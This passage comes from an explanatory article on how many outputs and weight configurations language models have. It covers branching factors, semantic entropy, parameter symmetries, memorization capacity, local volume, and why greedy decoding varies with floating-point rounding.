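On the same science and mathematics questions, Yang and colleagues measured a branching factor of 1.28 for the aligned Llama 3 70B, at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9. If that rate held for 500 tokens, the effective number of outputs would be

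1.28^500 ≈ 10^54

That is a tiny share of the 10^2,554 possible outputs, but still too many to list. A trillion computers, each listing a trillion outputs a second, would need more than 10^22 years.

The exponent depends heavily on the model, the task and the temperature. The base version of the same model had a branching factor of 1.31 on this test, 2% higher, because a low temperature narrows the choice for both versions. Over 500 tokens, that 2% multiplies the effective number of outputs by about 100,000. Across the six models in the test, branching factors ran from 1.23 to 1.35, which gives between 10^45 and 10^65 outputs. For stories at temperature 1, the branching factor of 2.17 after DPO corresponds to about 10^168 outputs of 500 tokens, and the 4.05 before any alignment to about 10^304.

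### Where the effective number misleads

Suppose one output has probability 0.9 and 10^100 others share the remaining 0.1 equally. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) uses word distributions of this shape, with one dominant item and a uniform remainder, to generate test texts with a chosen entropy. In this case

H = −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln(0.1 / 10^100) = 0.09 + 23.26 = 23.35 nats

and exp(H) is about 1.4 × 10^10. Those 14 billion effective outputs describe neither what a user would see nor what a complete test would have to cover. Nine runs in ten give the same text, while a list that covered 99% of the probability would need 9 × 10^99 entries. The entropy is an average of a very low surprise and a very high one, and no output has a surprise anywhere near it.

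A model that usually refuses a request with a stock sentence, but occasionally writes an essay, would behave somewhat like this. Under the theorem of Mudireddy and colleagues, the surprise per token will be close to the entropy along whichever answer the model gives, but the entropy along the refusal can be far from the entropy along the essay. For such a prompt, the probability of the most common output is worth reporting alongside exp(H).

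The branching factor also does not show where the branching happens. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one model chooses evenly between two tokens at each of two steps, while another chooses evenly among four tokens at the first step and has only one possible token at the second. Both have four equally likely outputs and a branching factor of 2, but the second model's output is settled after the first token.

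### Most of the branching happens at a few positions

Branching is very uneven in long reasoning texts. For *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Alibaba's Qwen3-8B solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and computed the entropy at more than a million positions. The entropy was below 0.01 at just over half the positions, so the next token there was practically certain. It was above 0.672 at only 20% of them. An entropy of 0.672 nats corresponds to 1.96 effective choices, so the model had fewer than two at four positions in five.

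*Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributing almost nothing to the total. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined two collections of mathematical reasoning, in which the 0.5% of tokens with the highest entropy had an entropy of at least about 1.55 to 1.60, or roughly five effective choices.

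An average of 1.28 effective choices per token, or 0.25 nats, is compatible with this. A 500-token answer with 1.28 effective choices at every token has about the same total entropy as one in which 400 tokens are certain and the other 100 have 3.4 effective choices each.

Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy positions "forking tokens". These are often words such as "however", "because" and "suppose", which begin a new step in the reasoning, while low-entropy tokens mostly finish a word or an expression. To check that forking tokens matter, they varied the temperature separately for the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy and for the rest. Lowering it for the forking tokens hurt accuracy much more than lowering it for the others. Raising it also worked far better for the forking tokens than for the others, where a higher temperature could turn the text into nonsense.

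They also restricted reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to the top fifth of tokens. This worked about as well as training on every token for the 8-billion-weight model and better for the 32-billion-weight model, which gained 7.7 points on the 2024 competition and 11.0 on the 2025 one. Training on only the other four fifths gave markedly worse results.

But different continuations do not always reflect different reasoning. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identified the tokens that set out the strategy of a solution. Most of these had high entropy, but they made up less than 10% of all high-entropy tokens. Most high-entropy tokens only varied the phrasing or the details of a calculation. Many of the 10^54 effective outputs must therefore be different wordings of the same answer.

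### Counting meanings instead of wordings

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy to deal with this. To calculate it, we add up the probabilities of all outputs with the same meaning and take the entropy of the totals. In the paper's example, a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The ordinary entropy is 0.94 nats, or 2.6 effective answers. Merging the two versions of Paris lowers it to 0.33 nats, or 1.4 effective meanings. If a reader only wants to know whether the toy model's forecast mentions rain, its 5.8 effective outputs likewise shrink to 2.0.

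Grouping real answers by meaning requires an automatic test of whether two texts mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and used a smaller language model to check whether one answer implied another when each was read together with the question. They put two answers in the same group if each implied the other. On 300 hand-labelled answers, this method was right 92.7% of the time for one set of questions and 95.5% for another.

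On TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz, ten answers to a question from a 30-billion-weight OPT model had an average of 1.9 distinct meanings when the model got the question right and 3.9 when it got it wrong. On questions about a passage supplied in the prompt, the averages were 1.3 and 1.8.

This difference makes semantic entropy useful for spotting errors. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compared it with ordinary entropy across 30 combinations of models and tasks. When a wrong answer was paired with a right one, semantic entropy was higher for the wrong answer 79% of the time, compared with 69% for ordinary entropy and the 50% expected from guessing. The method misses mistakes that a model makes every time, because consistent answers have low entropy whether or not they are true.

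Deciding whether two answers mean the same thing takes judgment. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, the procedure separated answers of "1998" from answers of "1 October 1998", and so it flagged a correct answer as unreliable. Longer texts are harder to compare, because two biographies of the same person may be consistent with each other yet cover different parts of a life. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies into single claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and measured semantic entropy separately for each question.

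Small samples also limit the count, since ten answers can show at most ten meanings. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the usual estimate from a few samples is too low, and corrected it by estimating how many meanings the sample had missed. The true number of meanings may well be small for short factual answers, but no one has a comparable count for a 500-token story.

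### Similar answers from different models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether different models favor different outputs. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and sampled 50 responses to each request at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. They scored how similar the responses were by comparing sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

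For responses from a single model, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models sometimes returned identical text. For example, two models from Alibaba's Qwen family both wrote the motto "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". Models from different developers also overlapped, with DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o sharing whole phrases in a product description.

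*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores exaggerate the effect. The original paper compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.1. Any two answers to the same request will score higher than that because they share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs in the original study, even under a sampling rule meant to increase variety. Some convergence remains, but less than the original comparison suggested.

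They also counted ideas directly. Fifteen newer models wrote 750 responses containing metaphors about time, and a language model labelled what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2, but this included responses that offered several metaphors. Among the 617 responses that gave just one, the river's share was 85% and the effective number was 1.9. As in the example where one output has probability 0.9, one answer dominates a long tail of rare ones, and exp(H) depends heavily on how much of the tail it includes. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

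Neither study measured how much people's answers to the same requests vary. People have compared time to a river since ancient times, so the models' answers may be less varied than human writing or may just reflect it. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of answers from paid volunteers but did not use it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

The wording of the request matters too. With prompts to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance.

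## How many weight configurations exist, and how many different models they give

The toy model's nine 16-bit weights have 2^144 possible configurations. In the same way, a model with N weights of b bits each has

(2^b)^N = 2^(bN)

possible weight configurations. For 8 billion weights at 16 bits each, bN is 128 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes. At 0.301 digits per bit, the number of configurations has about 3.9 × 10^10 digits. At 4 bits per weight, a common format for running models on cheaper hardware, it has a quarter as many, about 9.6 × 10^9. Even at 4 bits, the 1.6 trillion weights of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model give a number with 1.9 × 10^12 digits.

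Large language models have far fewer possible outputs than weight configurations. For the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, the number of configurations has about 58,000 times as many digits as the number of token sequences that fill its context window.

The formula counts every bit pattern a weight can have, including some that no working model uses. In bfloat16, the usual 16-bit format, 256 of the 65,536 patterns stand for infinity or for the result of an invalid calculation. Leaving them out shortens the count by about 14 million digits, which is less than 0.04% of its length.

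A stored model has a finite number of possible settings, because each weight is stored in a fixed number of bits. The bfloat16 format, for example, has only 128 values from 1 up to but not including 2, about 0.008 apart. With 32 bits, the steps are much finer and the count of possible settings has twice as many digits. By contrast, the mathematics of training allows infinitely many settings, because it treats each weight as a real number, and there is always another real number between any two.

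The number of different models these configurations give depends partly on what counts as different. If two models are different only when their outputs under greedy decoding differ, the toy model's 2^144 configurations give only 3^3 = 27 models, because any of three tokens can follow each of the three tokens. Counting models as different whenever their exact probabilities differ gives far more.

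### A network small enough to count

A neuron in a neural network computes a number from its inputs and passes it on. Here is a network with one input, x, and two neurons:

y = c · ReLU(ax) + d · ReLU(bx)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. If a = 2, b = −1, c = 3 and d = 5, one neuron responds only to positive inputs and the other only to negative ones. The output is 6x when x is positive and −5x when x is negative.

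Swapping the neurons along with their weights gives a = −1, b = 2, c = 5 and d = 3. This is a different weight configuration, but the network adds the same two terms in the opposite order. Doubling the original a and halving the original c also leaves the output unchanged, because ReLU(4x) is twice ReLU(2x). Such changes are called parameter symmetries, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogs them for many kinds of network.

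If each weight can only be −1, 0 or 1, the network has 3^4 = 81 configurations. Counting configurations that differ only by swapping the two neurons as one leaves 45, slightly more than half, because swapping two identical neurons changes nothing. These 45 configurations compute only 13 different functions, partly because when a is zero, its neuron always outputs zero, so the value of c makes no difference.

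Some functions also come from many more of the 81 configurations than others. Twenty-nine configurations give the function that is zero for every input, two give the absolute value function, and only one gives the function that doubles positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

Szymanski, McCane and Albert (2018), in *The effect of the choice of neural network depth and breadth*, did a similar count by computer for a network with one input, four neurons and 12 weights. They compared its outputs at 1,001 inputs between −1 and 1, separately for ReLU and for two smooth alternatives, tanh and sigmoid.

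| Values a weight can take | Configurations | After merging reorderings | Functions with ReLU | Functions with tanh | Functions with sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 1 | 4,096 | 330 | 41 | 25 | 125 |
| −1, 0, 1 | 531,441 | 27,405 | 277 | 321 | 2,121 |

Four neurons have 4! = 24 possible orders, and dividing the number of configurations by 24 approximates the merged count when the numbers are large. Szymanski and colleagues present this kind of formula as an upper bound, but it can give too low a count, because configurations with identical neurons have fewer than 24 distinct orders. In the first row it gives 171, while the true count is 330. In the second row it gives 22,143, which is much closer to the true count.

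The number of functions also depends on depth. When the neurons were arranged in two layers of two, the network still had 12 weights but only four equivalent orders of its neurons, and it gave more functions in every case. With sigmoid and three possible values per weight, it gave 16,169 functions instead of 2,121.

Most of the reduction in these tiny networks occurs because different sums often come out equal when every weight is −1, 0 or 1. Such coincidences should be much rarer when each weight has 65,536 possible values, so the tiny networks are a poor guide to the proportion of duplicates in a large model.

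### The symmetries of a transformer

In Llama-style models, each neuron in a transformer layer multiplies two signals, "gate" and "up", and sends the product through "down" weights. Reordering the neurons leaves the layer's output unchanged. So does multiplying a neuron's up weights by any nonzero number and dividing its down weights by the same number (Kim, 2026, *Same Function, Different Gradients*). The gate weights can't be rescaled this way, because the gate signal passes through a curved function, whose output does not scale in proportion to its input. For similar reasons, blending neurons with one another would change the output.

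The attention block has several heads, each of which computes its own weighted average over the text so far. A head turns each token into three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value. To score one token against another, the head multiplies the matching entries of the first token's query and the second token's key, then adds the products. The head uses these scores to average the values, and the output weights pass the result on.

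An attention head's scores depend only on the combination of queries and keys, so doubling all the queries and halving all the keys leaves every score the same. More generally, the entries of the queries can be mixed in any reversible way if a matching change to the keys undoes the effect. Values and output weights can be changed together in the same way without affecting the head's output. Each such mixture is described by an invertible matrix, which has 128 × 128 = 16,384 free entries for lists of 128 numbers.

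*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier proof that these mixtures and reorderings of the heads are the only symmetries of a standard attention block, apart from exceptional cases. It then adds rotary position encoding, which most recent open models use to track word order. This encoding divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the score reflects how far apart two tokens are.

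These rotations come between the query and the key, so a mixture of the queries now cancels only if it has the same effect before and after a rotation, and few mixtures do. Each pair can still be rotated by a fixed angle and rescaled, which gives two free numbers per pair, or one per entry in the list. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) gives the same total. For a list of 128 entries, rotary encoding therefore reduces the free numbers from 16,384 to 128. It does not affect the values, so the value and output weights keep all 16,384.

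Many models save memory by sharing one set of keys and values among several query heads. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) explains that all heads in such a group must use the same change, so each group has one rescaling rather than one per head.

### How much the symmetries reduce the count

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each. One layer's neurons can be ordered in 14,336! ways, a number with about 53,360 digits. Over all 32 layers, reordering accounts for 1.7 million of the 3.9 × 10^10 digits in the number of weight configurations, or about one digit in 23,000.

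The other symmetries can produce only a limited number of stored versions of a model, because each weight is stored in 16 bits. A symmetry with k free numbers can produce at most about 65,536^k versions, since k of the changed weights usually determine the rest. Each free number therefore removes at most about 4.8 digits from the count, as many as deleting one weight would.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 query heads per layer in eight groups, and each head uses lists of 128 numbers. The model also passes a list of 4,096 numbers per token from layer to layer. These longer lists can also be rotated if the weights that read and write them are rotated to match. *GaugeQuant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) describes several compression methods that depend on this. The last row of the table also includes the multipliers that rescale the lists before each block.

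| Symmetry | Free numbers in Llama 3.1 8B | Digits removed, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering neurons | None | 1.7 million |
| Reordering attention heads | None | 500 |
| Rescaling neurons | 458,752 | 2.2 million |
| Mixing queries and keys | 32,768 | 0.16 million |
| Mixing values | 4,194,304 | 20 million |
| Rotating and rescaling the lists passed between layers | 8,652,800 | 42 million |

Together, these remove at most 66 million digits, or 0.17% of the total. Each model has an astronomical number of equivalent copies, but the number of configurations is so much larger that dividing it by the number of copies barely shortens it.

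The true reduction is probably smaller, because most of these changes are exact only in ideal arithmetic. Doubling a bfloat16 weight is exact unless the value is very large, because the format stores powers of two separately. But dividing 5 by 3 requires rounding, and a rotation usually does too, so the new configuration is only approximately equivalent to the old one.

Two models that are nearly identical at 16 bits can behave quite differently at 4. Bento and Seabra trained two versions of Qwen-2.5 0.5B, one with learned rotations that spread out unusually large values. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise per token, for which lower is better. Both versions scored 9.56 at 16 bits, but with 4-bit weights the ordinary version scored 27.69 and the rotated one 16.76. The test used only 2,048 tokens of text, and part of the rotation requires an extra multiplication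 while the model runs.

Functionally equivalent configurations can also behave differently after the same modification. Kim rescaled the attention heads of a small text classifier, which left its predictions unchanged. A standard method for removing unimportant heads was then used to remove 22 heads from each version, and four of the 22 differed. One version kept an accuracy of 95%, while the other fell to 51%, about the level of guessing. The method ranks heads by gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's error is to each weight, and rescaling the weights changes the gradients.

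### Covering numbers

A covering number is the smallest number of functions needed so that every function in a family is within a distance ε of at least one of them on every input. A smaller ε requires more functions. This measure can be more useful than counting every distinct function when tiny differences between functions don't matter.

If a network has S weights within a fixed range, and each affects the output independently, the covering number grows roughly as (1/ε)^S. In November 2026, Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, proved that symmetries lower this to at most

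(C / G) × (1/ε)^(S − H)

Here H is the number of neurons that can be rescaled independently, G is the number of equivalent orders of the neurons, and C depends on the network but not on ε. They also proved that the exponent S − H cannot be improved. The division by G is known to be the best possible only for some networks, including those with one layer of neurons.

The two-neuron network shows why H is subtracted. It has four weights and two neurons that can be rescaled, so the subtraction gives 4 − 2 = 2. When a is positive and b is negative, two numbers, the slopes on each side of zero, completely determine the network's output.

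Deng and colleagues also checked the exponent numerically by counting the independent ways that adjusting a network's weights can change its outputs. They counted 2,705 for a network with 2,817 weights and 112 neurons, which is exactly S − H. The count equaled S − H for all nine ReLU architectures they tried.

In a small network these corrections can be large. With one input and one layer of 128 neurons, the exponent falls by about a third, which shrinks the bound by a factor of 10^256 at ε = 0.01. Accounting for reordering shrinks it by another factor of 10^215. But as layers get wider, the number of weights grows much faster than the number of neurons, so in a deep network with 4,096 neurons per layer, H is only about 0.02% of S.

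The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with ReLU or a close variant. It does not cover transformers, whose attention heads and gated neurons have different symmetries. The corresponding calculation for Llama would subtract the 13 million free numbers in the table from the model's 8 billion weights, but this is only an analogy.

### A lower bound from memory

Configurations related by a known symmetry are certainly equivalent, but the rest are not necessarily different. The amount of data a model can memorize helps show that configurations differ.

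Suppose training can make a model store any string of B bits, and we can recover the string from the model's outputs. There are 2^B such strings, and each requires a different function, because we would recover the same string from two models with the same outputs. The model family therefore contains at least 2^B functions.

The argument also works when models store the data imperfectly. If the trained models carry an average of B bits of information about randomly chosen data, the entropy of the set of trained models must be at least B bits. A set of M functions has an entropy of at most log₂ M bits, so M is again at least 2^B.

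Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured B by training small GPT-2-style models on random tokens. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits. The data had no patterns to learn, so a model could predict it better than chance only by memorizing it. The better the model's predictions, the fewer bits a compression program needs to record the data using them, and the number of bits saved is the amount the model has stored.

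As Morris and colleagues added data, the saving rose and then leveled off. For a model with 6.86 million weights, it leveled off at 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 bits per weight. Across models with 100,000 to 20 million weights, they estimated the capacity at about 3.6 bits per weight. Training may not have found the best way to store the data, so the true capacity could be higher.

Training models at 32 bits instead of in bfloat16 raised their average measured capacity by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, even though doubling the storage squares the number of configurations.

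Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier found about 2 bits per weight, using invented biographies instead of random tokens. *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model had to see each fact 1,000 times during training to reach that figure. With 100 repetitions, it was 1 bit per weight.

Basareh and colleagues published their own measurements in October 2026. They generated random facts, each linking a subject and a relation to an object, as in "Paris, capital of, France". They then searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn every fact, where width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The required width grew only logarithmically as the number of facts rose from 45 to 49,920. From this, they suggest that language models may have substantially greater capacity than earlier studies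 indicate.

This does not show that each weight holds more. Every subject in the experiment had its own token, and the model stores a list of weights for each token. In the largest test, those lists contained 99% of the weights. When the researchers counted all the weights, capacity was between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per weight for the six largest sets of facts and seemed to be leveling off.

Another of their experiments supports this reading. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 and reduced the number of subjects from 9,216 to 96, which shrank the table. The required width rose from 6 to 45. The paper's formulas give a capacity of about 2.2 bits per weight with the large table and 1.8 with the small one, so the storage had mostly moved from one part of the model to another.

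Their test is stricter than Morris and colleagues' because it requires the correct object to be the model's top choice for every fact. Different sets of facts must therefore give different models even under greedy decoding. The 3.6-bit figure includes partial credit for raising the probability of the right token, so it counts functions that differ in their probabilities.

### Extending the bound to 8 billion weights

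At 3.6 bits per weight, 8 billion weights would store 28.8 billion bits. The model family would then contain at least about

2^(2.88 × 10^10) ≈ 10^(8.7 × 10^9)

different functions. At 2 bits per weight, the exponent would be 4.8 × 10^9. Both figures are extrapolations. The largest model in the capacity tests of Morris and colleagues had 20 million weights, 400 times fewer.

Some indirect evidence suggests that capacity continues to grow with model size. Morris and colleagues used their capacity estimate to predict how easily an outsider could tell whether a text had been in a model's training data, then tested the predictions on models with 125 million and 1.5 billion weights. Four of the six predictions were within three points of the measured score on a 100-point scale, and the other two were off by four and nine points.

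Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked 93 open models 1,400 factual questions, many about obscure people and places. The models ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of weights. For models that use only some of their weights for each token, the total number of weights predicted accuracy better than the number in use. This suggests that larger models store more facts, but it does not measure how many bits each weight stores.

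If the extrapolation holds, the number of functions an 8-billion-weight model can represent at 16 bits has between 8.7 billion and 39 billion digits. The lower figure does not apply to the 4-bit version because the measurements used 16-bit weights.

Almost all the functions counted in the lower bound are useless as language models, because the argument counts models that have memorized different random strings. It doesn't show how many models can hold a conversation.

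### The chance of drawing a trained model at random

Training starts from random weights, usually drawn from a bell curve centered on zero. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the chance that such a draw would happen to produce something very similar to a particular trained model. They call this chance the model's local volume. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, the estimate was

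1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8)

or one in a number with 360 million zeros.

Two models counted as "very similar" if the average KL divergence between their predictions was below 0.01 nats. The researchers started at the trained weights, picked a random direction and moved along it until the predictions had changed by that amount. They repeated this for many directions and used the distances to calculate how much of the bell curve lay within the boundary.

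The volume is hard to estimate from a sample of directions because it grows extremely fast with distance in so many dimensions. In a space with 31 million dimensions, increasing every distance by 1% multiplies the volume by about 10^134,000. A few rare directions in which the model can move unusually far may therefore account for nearly all the volume, and a sample will probably miss them. Scherlis and Belrose reduced the problem by favoring directions in which the predictions change slowly, but they still treat their result as a lower bound on the volume. The true chance is probably higher than the estimate and is extremely unlikely to be much lower.

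The exponent is surprisingly large. Writing down 31 million weights takes about 149 million decimal digits at 16 bits per weight and 299 million at 32 bits. Choosing every bit by coin toss would produce the exact 16-bit weights with a chance of about 1 in 10^(1.5 × 10^8). That is far higher than the estimated chance of drawing *anything similar* from the bell curve.

One reason is that coin tosses make every bit pattern equally likely, including those for large numbers, while the bell curve strongly favors values near zero. Training can move weights far from where they started, and under the bell curve a value ten standard deviations from zero is about 10^22 times less likely than a value near zero. A model with many such weights would therefore have a minuscule chance of being drawn. The other reason is that the estimator tends to understate the volume. The published figures do not show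 how much each reason contributes.

The strict definition of similarity does not explain the gap. Scherlis and Belrose found that the volume grew roughly in proportion to the cutoff raised to half the number of weights. Loosening the cutoff from 0.01 nats to 1 nat would therefore lower the exponent by only about 31 million, to about 330 million. Including the equivalent copies made by reordering neurons would lower it by only thousands.

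Scherlis and Belrose also interpret the exponent as a measure of how much information the trained model contains. For Pythia it is 39 bits per weight, which is too high if 16 bits per weight are enough to specify the model exactly. Comparisons between similar models may still be informative if their estimates are off by similar amounts.

### Does training favor functions with many configurations?

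A model with billions of weights could fit its training data in an enormous number of ways, most of which would fail on new data. Training still tends to find ones that work. According to the volume hypothesis, this is because simple functions, which tend to generalize well, occupy much more of the space of weight configurations than complicated ones, so training is more likely to reach them.

Suppose the only training data for the two-neuron network with weights of −1, 0 or 1 is that the output should be 0 when x = 1. Of the 81 configurations, 51 fit. One picked at random from these has a 57% chance of also giving 0 when x = −1, a 20% chance each of giving 1 or −1, and a 2% chance each of giving 2 or −2. Random selection usually gives the function that is zero everywhere because more configurations produce it than any other function, even though nothing in the procedure explicitly favors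 simplicity.

Real networks show similar behavior in some experiments. Scherlis and Belrose describe work by Chiang and colleagues, who repeatedly drew random weights until a network fit its training data. On very simple tasks, these networks did about as well on new data as networks trained in the usual way. Teney and colleagues found that networks with random weights tend to compute very simple functions. Mingard and colleagues found that, among functions that fit the data, ordinary training reaches each one roughly as often as randomly sampling weights would.

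Scherlis and Belrose tested a prediction of the hypothesis on an image classifier with 3.4 million weights. They trained one version normally and "poisoned" another by rewarding it for mistakes on a separate set of images, while still requiring it to do well on its training data. As predicted, the poisoned version generalized worse and had a smaller local volume. Its volume was smaller even when measured on the ordinary training images, where the two versions behaved alike. In Pythia 31M, local volume fell during training, which is consistent with the model learning something more complex.

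The strongest version of the hypothesis is that training samples at random from all configurations, weighted only by how well they fit. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. Training follows the slope of the error, so it settles much faster along steep directions than along shallow ones and does not sample evenly within a region of good solutions. They find it more plausible that volume influences *which* region training ends up in. Their results are consistent with this but do not measure how often training reaches each region.

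Local volume also depends on which weights implement a function. Multiplying some weights by 100 and dividing others by 100 can leave every output unchanged while moving the configuration to a much less likely part of the bell curve. Deng and colleagues cite a related 2017 proof by Dinh and colleagues that rescaling a simple ReLU network can make its error rise arbitrarily steeply around a solution without changing what the network computes. A function's total share of the space includes all its configurations, but a local volume measures only the region around one of them. A smaller local volume is therefore evidence of a more complex function only if training leaves the compared networks' weights at similar scales.

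## Why the same prompt and weights can give different text

Sending the same prompt to the same model twice can produce different texts, most obviously because of sampling. Greedy decoding involves no random draws, but its output also varies in practice because computers round the results of their calculations.

### One different draw

If two runs of the toy model sample from *snow* at temperature 1, they pick the same first token with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. Suppose one picks *sun* and the other *rain*. The next token is then *rain* with probability 0.35 in the first run and 0.9 in the second. In a real model, one different token can change the probabilities at every later step. Most runs that diverge do so at one of the few forking tokens, where the model has several likely choices.

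A developer can make the draws repeatable by fixing the seed, the starting value from which the software generates its random numbers. To choose the first token after *snow*, the software might draw a number between 0 and 1 and pick *sun* if it is below 0.6. If the number is 0.60005, the software picks *rain*, but a tiny error that moves the boundary to 0.6001 would make it pick *sun*. A fixed seed therefore guarantees the same text only if the probabilities are exactly the same each time.

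### The order of a sum

In ordinary arithmetic, (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c). On a computer the two can differ, because it rounds after every addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, where the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. But 1 + 0.0027 rounds to 1, and adding 0.0016 to that gives 1 again.

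With 32 bits per number, both orders give the same result in this example. Higher precision does not always eliminate the effect of order. The sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 depends on the order in both formats, but the difference is far smaller with 32 bits.

A language model adds up thousands of products to compute a single activation. GPUs, the chips that run most models, split such a sum into parts, add up the parts at the same time and then combine the results. The program that does this on the chip is called a kernel, and the software picks a kernel to suit the chip and the size of the calculation. Providers usually process several requests together in a batch, so the number of other requests can change the order of the additions. Using a different number or type of GPUs can change it too. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong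 and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for the fastest kernel settings on three types of GPU. The same settings were fastest on all three for only three of nine calculations.

These differences are not random in the way that sampling is. Khan and Kumar R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, repeated the same greedy calculation on the same machine for 60 prompts and got identical text every time. Differences can appear when the calculation changes shape, but they don't always. In tests of a small Qwen-2.5 model, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found that batching had no effect on sequences of 512 tokens. At 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the logits but batches of 32 did not. Testing only at 512 tokens would therefore wrongly suggest that batching never affects this model.

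### From a rounding error to a different token

Let z₁ and z₂ be the two highest logits in one run, and suppose that different rounding changes them by e₁ and e₂ in another. The second token overtakes the first exactly when

e₂ − e₁ > z₁ − z₂

The right-hand side is the logit margin. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) states the same condition for every token in the vocabulary, since a token in third place can also end up first if the errors raise its logit enough relative to the others.

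Between 16 and 32, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart. If the top two logits are 20.125 and 20, lowering the first or raising the second by one step produces a tie, and doing both reverses their order. In one of Khan and Kumar R's examples, the margin between the top two tokens after the words "Two-thirds of the remainder are to" was 0.25. The reference run continued with "her" and another run with "family". After that, greedy decoding continued from a different context in each run, as it would have if random sampling had drawn different tokens.

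Most steps are not close to a tie. Cooper and colleagues measured margins at 2.6 million positions in three models and found medians between 4 and 19, with about 1% of positions within 0.1 of a tie. Du and colleagues compared prompts where two runs diverged with prompts where they agreed. The median margin was about 0.00001 at the step where the runs diverged, and 5.9 at matched steps in the prompts where they agreed. The rounding errors accumulated inside the network were about the same size in both groups, so the margin mattered much more than the size of the error.

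The size of the errors depends on the number format. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared bfloat16 with float16, another 16-bit format, which covers a smaller range but records each number with three more binary digits. The smallest error was exactly 2³ = 8 times larger in bfloat16 than in float16, and 2¹³ = 8,192 times larger in float16 than in 32-bit arithmetic. The spacing between the numbers each format can represent differs by the same ratios. Over 32,640 steps, batching changed the top token 320 times in bfloat16, 45 times in float16 and never in 32-bit arithmetic.

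### How often outputs diverge

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 settings: every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The largest effect was in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that writes out long working before it answers. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition in bfloat16, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the settings. The length of its answer to a given problem had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens on average. In 32-bit arithmetic, both standard deviations were zero.

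The paper's abstract understates these results by describing them as up to 9% variation in accuracy and a 9,000-token difference in length. With 12 settings, a standard deviation of 9 points means the best and worst settings were at least 17 points apart.

AIME has only 30 problems, however, so each answer is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation of the same model's accuracy was only 1 point, even though more than 90% of its answers had different text in at least some settings. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2.2% of its answers had different text. The accuracy of the two models that did not write long reasoning also varied less on AIME, with standard deviations below 2 points.

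Sampling did not remove the effect. Yuan and colleagues averaged Qwen-2.5 7B's AIME accuracy over 16 sampled attempts in each of six settings. In 32-bit arithmetic, the average was identical in all six, which implies that the random draws were the same each time. In bfloat16, the average had a standard deviation of 0.7 points across the settings. Results for the reasoning models were less consistent. With 64 attempts, one varied more in 32-bit arithmetic than in bfloat16.

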